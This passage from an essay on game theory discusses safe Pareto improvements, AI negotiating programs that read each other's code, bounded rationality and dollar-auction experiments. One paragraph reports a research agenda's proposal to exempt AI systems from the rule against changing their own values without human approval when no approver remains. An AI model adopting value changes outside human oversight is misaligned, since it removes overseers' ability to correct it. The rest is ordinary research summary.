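In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), the players replace a dispute over a seaway with a "token game". They commit to act in the real dispute according to the game's result, then choose symbolic moves that match the real ones. A payoff of v in the original game becomes 0.6 × v + 2. This raises any payoff below 5 but leaves each player's preferences unchanged, so they should play as before. However, a loss of a million would only shrink to about 600,000. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) constructs a similar game for a version of Chicken by letting the players also commit to payments.

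The players in the seaway dispute don't have to read each other's minds, as long as others can check afterwards whether each side kept its promise. A court could do this if the players had signed a contract.

### When the programs can read each other

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) assumes much more transparency. Each player submits a program that can read the other program's code before it acts. In the paper's example, two people send AI assistants to arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree on a slot, both people get nothing. Each person may tell his assistant to insist on his favourite slot because he expects the other to give way.

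A "renegotiation program" makes the same demand as before. If the demands clash and the other program also renegotiates, the programs look for an outcome that is better for both people. Here they could settle on slot 3, which gives each person 1 instead of nothing.

The players might still disagree about which improvement to accept. Each therefore submits a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other's program, and the programs choose from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a player loses nothing by including outcomes that guarantee each player a certain minimum. This minimum is that player's lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. In the meeting example, the minimum is 1, which is also what a player gets by giving way completely.

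Ann can safely offer Ben this much, because he can't gain by provoking a clash that leaves him no better off than surrendering. If she offered more, he might have a reason to hold out for it. A similar procedure that Yudkowsky described in 2013 also guarantees this minimum when everyone uses it. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of the 2024 paper, points out that he didn't prove that each player would choose to take part.

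The minimum that renegotiation guarantees doesn't depend on how bad the clash would have been. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing 10, and each would lose a million in a clash. Each would get nothing by surrendering, so renegotiation guarantees each of them at least zero. The minimum would still be zero if each stood to lose a trillion. But if Ben can go into debt without limit, surrender has no worst outcome, so renegotiation can't guarantee a minimum.

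### Would the cushion make people greedier?

People who know that a collision won't hurt may demand more. If Ben expects Ann to do this, he will refuse to take part. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume that players don't expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate. They also assume that everyone knows everyone's payoffs, that the programs can read each other perfectly, and that the players choose their programs independently. These assumptions are strong for two governments and completely unrealistic for the alley.

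DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, sets out to relax or test several of these assumptions. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument still holds when one side commits first, but that work needs checking. The agenda also finds a flaw in the 2024 program, which offers its fallback even to someone who renegotiates more aggressively because the fallback is available. Making the offer conditional seems to fix this, though the fix also needs formal confirmation.

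The agenda considers two ways to require that the cushion doesn't raise anyone's demands. Under the first, Ann must demand the same amount whether or not Ben takes part. Under the second, she must demand what she would have demanded if she had known in advance that he wouldn't. Suppose she asks for 60 per cent in either case, but only because she thinks he will probably take part, and would have asked for 50 if she had known he wouldn't. She meets only the first requirement. If Ben then stays out, her higher demand makes a real collision more likely. The second requirement therefore seems safer, but the agenda leaves open whether it is necessary.

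The order of commitments may matter. A negotiator that already has its surrogate goal will dislike the threats it provokes, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. But if Ben sets his demands first, knowing that later threats will only involve a water gun, he has little to lose by asking for too much.

The agenda also warns that AI developers could accidentally rule out such arrangements. For example, they might forbid a system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when nobody is left to give approval. The Center also plans to test whether current AI models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives.

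## What do limits on money, memory and computation change?

Ben has to know Ann's payoffs and randomise accurately to refuse threats at the right rate. Some of the schemes for softening threats also require him to read her program. Real people and machines have limited time, memory and money, so none of them can recite an endless number. These limits make the policies harder to follow, but they might also end the escalation, because neither side can raise the stakes beyond the largest possible move.

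### A limit on the length of a number

In Armstrong's game, two players each name an integer in private, and neither has a best choice. One reader of *Higher than the most high* suggested that Omega should accept only a program, in a fixed language, that prints the number in full. This rules out answers such as "my opponent's number plus one". Suppose Omega also limits each program to k symbols. There are finitely many such programs, so there is a largest number that one of them can print before stopping. Mrs X can tie with that number but can't beat it, so it is a best choice whatever she does. If both players name it, they are in equilibrium without randomising.

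No program can identify the winning number for every k, because the number grows faster with k than any function a program can calculate, as the function B does in de Blanc's proof. No reliable set of axioms can prove which number wins for every k either, since a program could then find each winner by checking every possible proof in turn.

In practice, each player submits the best program she can find. An ambitious program may never stop, in which case she loses to any player whose program stops.

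A limit on length does little to protect Pascal, because the mugger can use up-arrows to name a vast number in six characters. If Pascal considers only hypotheses of up to k symbols, his expected utility is a finite sum, so de Blanc's theorem doesn't apply. But the largest stakes dominate the sum, and allowing a few more symbols could reverse his decision, so he would need a reason for his choice of k.

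### Putting a price on thought

Game theorists have more often limited players' memory. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) describes two traditions. Neyman (1985) restricted players to finite automata, simple machines with a limited number of internal states. Rubinstein (1986) let players choose any automaton but made their utility depend on how many states it had.

Halpern and Pass allow more general machines and can charge for time, memory or randomness. Suppose you win $2 for saying correctly whether a large odd number is prime, lose $1,000 for a wrong answer, and get $1 for declining to guess. You should work out the answer if the computation is free, but decline if it costs more than $1.

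Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, N. In each round, both players get 3 if they cooperate and −3 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets −5. Both should defect in the last round because no later rounds remain. They therefore have no reason to cooperate in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they always defect in the only equilibrium.

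Now suppose that memory has a price. A player who follows "tit for tat" cooperates first and then copies whatever the other did last. The best reply to this is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2. But that requires keeping count of the rounds. If each round is worth δ times as much as the one before, with δ between 0.5 and 1, counting isn't worthwhile when

price of memory ≥ 2 × δᴺ

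Tit for tat is then an equilibrium for any game longer than two rounds. If δ is 0.9 and the penalty for using memory is 0.01, the game must last at least 51 rounds.

This plausibly explains why people cooperate, but only if the price of memory rises with the stakes. If we multiply every payoff by a million and leave the price at 0.01, cooperation requires 182 rounds. For any fixed number of rounds, large enough stakes make it worthwhile to count the rounds again, and the players go back to defecting.

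The result also depends on how we measure memory. Halpern and Pass treat tit for tat as needing only one state, because the machine takes the other player's last move as input when it selects its own. If a machine needs a separate state for each move it can make, tit for tat needs two. Against another player who uses tit for tat, a player never needs the state for defecting, so if she loses utility for each state, she does better with a machine that can only cooperate. The other player can then exploit her. Successful threats have the same problem in general, because the player who makes the threat loses utility by remembering a punishment that she never carries out.

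A game can lose its equilibrium when computation reduces the players' payoffs. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. Suppose that randomising gives a player a slightly lower payoff than playing a fixed move, because it takes more computation. Some fixed move always does at least as well against the opponent and avoids this reduction, so neither player randomises. But when both players use fixed moves, at least one of them would do better to switch, so no equilibrium remains. Random quitting in the dollar auction has the same weakness, since a bidder who is indifferent between quitting and raising would do better to pick one than to randomise between them.

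Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists if randomising carries no penalty, but their proof allows only finitely many actions, so it doesn't cover a game in which someone can always name a larger number. They also don't penalise players for working out which machine to use, because they assume players already know this from experience. That may be true of tennis players, but Pascal has never dealt with a mugger who claims to be an Operator from the Seventh Dimension.

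### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon, an early advocate of taking such limits seriously, proposed that people "satisfice", meaning they accept the first option that is good enough. One way to make this precise is to accept any option whose value is within a small amount, ε, of the best achievable.

Settling for a choice within ε of the best possible utility helps when utility has a limit. Suppose Pascal may name any number of happy days for himself, and values them by the earlier formula with a limit of a million Utils. A trillion days brings him within 1 Util of the limit, so if ε is 1 Util, he can settle for that number. If his utility has no limit, then whatever number he names, some larger number would give him over ε more utility, however large ε is.

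It also fails in the larger-integer game, even though only 1 unit is at stake. Whatever lottery Mrs X uses, some number beats her almost every time. You would both be satisfied only if each of you won with a probability of about 1 − ε or more. Your chances can't add up to more than 1, so ε would have to be at least a half.

Pascal could decide that, say, ten happy days are enough, without comparing them with the best option. Or he could limit how long he thinks. Halpern and Pass consider an agent who has to guess which of two equally likely possibilities is true, and who loses some utility for each piece of evidence she reads. Suppose a correct guess is worth 1, and each piece of evidence lowers her utility by 0.015 and points the right way 70 per cent of the time. After seven pieces, she guesses correctly 87.4 per cent of the time. Reading two more would raise this by only 2.7 percentage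 points, worth 0.027, and lower her utility by 0.03, so she should stop at seven.

If a correct guess is worth a million, however, she should read 149 pieces. A mugger can therefore keep getting more of Pascal's attention by raising the number he names.

Fixing the stopping point in advance prevents this. Pascal might resolve to walk away from anyone who names a number above a billion, which would save him time and stop the two strangers from outbidding each other indefinitely. But he would also walk away from anyone who told him, correctly, that ten quadrillion people might live in the future.

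He still has to justify the figure of a billion. He could say that listening to larger claims isn't worth the effort, but to show this he would have to weigh that effort against the chance that a claim is true times the stake, which is the calculation he was trying to avoid. He could choose the figure because it lets him keep his wallet, but that is no better than adjusting his credence for the same reason. A better defence is that the rule, like a policy of refusal, discourages muggers from approaching him. This defence depends on how muggers respond to the rule and has nothing to do with how hard it is to think.

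### How people bid

The dollar auction is a convenient way to study whether people keep to such limits. Conversable Economist quotes Shubik's advice to run the auction with a large crowd at a party where spirits are high, so that people don't start to calculate until at least two bids have been made. In *Too Much Invested to Quit*, Teger (1980) brought the game into the laboratory and used it to discuss marriages, labour disputes and price wars. A newsletter article, *How much will you give me for my $20 bill*, reports that the psychologist Max Bazerman auctioned $20 bills to his MBA students almost 200 times. The top two bids never totalled less than $39, and once reached $407. These figures are second-hand and come from noisy classrooms.

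In *Competitive Escalation and Interventions*, Hafenbrädl and Woike ran auctions for 10 Swiss francs without spectators. The bidders were 112 students and 28 executives, who bid by computer in groups of four. Everyone had to pass a test on the rules first, and the smallest raise was a quarter of a franc. Each row of the table covers seven groups.

| Bidders | Average highest bid | Average second bid | Total paid | Groups bidding above 10 |
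|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first auction | 14.64 | 13.89 | 28.53 | 6 |
| Executives, first auction | 15.32 | 14.96 | 30.28 | 4 |
| Students who set themselves a limit | 29.93 | 28.21 | 58.14 | 5 |
| Students told how earlier groups had done | 7.11 | 6.64 | 13.75 | 1 |
| The first students, second auction | 5.39 | 4.32 | 9.71 | 1 |
| The executives, second auction | 8.14 | 6.57 | 14.71 | 3 |

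Ødegaard and Zheng proved that bidders in equilibrium pay, on average, no more than the prize is worth. The students and executives paid about three times its value in their first auction. No one seemed to use O'Neill's opening bid, which would have been 8.75 francs if each player had 38 francs to spend.

Setting a limit didn't help. Of the 28 students who chose a maximum before the auction, 11 bid more than it, even though the screen showed the limit in red once they passed it. One of these auctions reached 111 francs and accounts for much of the high average, but the median winning bid was still 12.75 francs.

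Hafenbrädl and Woike then ran larger experiments online, with 193 and 1,001 Americans. Each person bid for 50 cents against a computer that was programmed from earlier players' behaviour and dropped out only after the bidding reached 110 cents. Among people who had no preparation, the highest bids averaged 64.6 cents in the smaller experiment and 42.2 in the larger one. The share who bid more than 50 cents fell from 54 to 26 per cent. Hafenbrädl and Woike suggest that the money mattered more to the second group because it made up more of their earnings. The larger sample deserves more weight, so overbidding is probably less common than the classroom stories suggest. But 95 per cent of unprepared bidders in the larger experiment lost money. Of those who set themselves a limit, 73 per cent broke it in the smaller experiment and 61 per cent in the larger one.

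### Why they overbid

People may enter because they don't foresee that the winner can lose money. To test this, Hafenbrädl and Woike asked some online bidders to imagine bidding 48 cents and then being topped by a bid of 50. This made little difference, and their highest bids still averaged 59.6 cents. With only about 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but clearly many people enter even after imagining how they could lose money.

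In a level-k model, one of economists' two standard models of limited reasoning, each player thinks one step further than she believes her rival does. A level-0 player acts at random, for example by quitting half the time. In the auction for 10 francs, raising is worthwhile whenever the rival's chance of quitting is above 5 per cent, so a level-1 player always raises. A level-2 player expects this and stays out. The model therefore predicts either almost no bidding or bidding until the money runs out. Most of the student auctions ended between these extremes, with a median winning bid of 13 francs in the first experiment.

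In a quantal-response model, players make mistakes, but make fewer of them when mistakes cost more. A simple two-player version predicts that mistakes reduce overbidding. Without mistakes, bidders who quit at random have a 5 per cent chance of quitting at each turn. Mistakes push the probability of either option towards 50 per cent, so bidders quit more often. If the chance of quitting rises to 10 per cent, the average number of raises after the opening bid falls from 19 to 9. Mistakes could raise the average in a different game, where each player chooses a single maximum bid at the start.

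Either model could fit the bids if people enjoyed winning enough, but such people would also overbid in an ordinary auction, where only the winner pays. In the same two-player calculation, winning would have to be worth about 19 francs on top of the prize for bidders to pay 28.53 francs between them. When Hafenbrädl and Woike ran ordinary auctions with students from the same pool, the winning bids averaged 9.46 francs and never exceeded 10.50.

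So the urge to continue seems to grow during the dollar auction itself. Sunk costs, the money a bidder has already lost whatever she does next, could explain this. Ned Augenblick's *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* studies a similar kind of auction and tries to separate the effect of sunk costs from a taste for risk or for winning. Someone who likes risk or winning should bid too often from the start, whereas someone swayed by sunk costs should find it harder to quit the more she has spent.

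Hafenbrädl and Woike put more weight on rivalry. They think competition excites people in a way they can't imagine beforehand, which would explain why people ignore their own limits. Many online bidders described something like this, and one wrote, "I wanted to win no matter the cost". People who reported more excitement also bid more, but they reported it after the auction, so it isn't clear which caused which.

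Experience helps more than planning. The students who played a second time together paid slightly less than the prize was worth, and people also bid less after seeing others' losses. *The Dollar Auction Game* (Morone, Nuzzo and Caferra, 2019) likewise reports that players rarely reached equilibrium but learned over repeated rounds. Groups decided better than individuals at first, but individuals had nearly caught up by the end.

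People learn this way only if they have to pay for their mistakes. Hafenbrädl and Woike's students earned about 38 francs in a session and were sure to keep at least 3, so the last raises in the auction that reached 111 francs probably cost the bidders nothing. Something similar may have happened in a class taught by J. Keith Murnighan, where a $20 bill sold for $2,000 shortly after another had sold for $54. Murnighan didn't make the bidders pay the full amount, and Hafenbrädl and Woike note that the bidders may have expected this. O'Neill's budgets prevented escalation because nobody could bid more than she had. When bidders' losses are limited but their bids are not, raising eventually costs them nothing extra.
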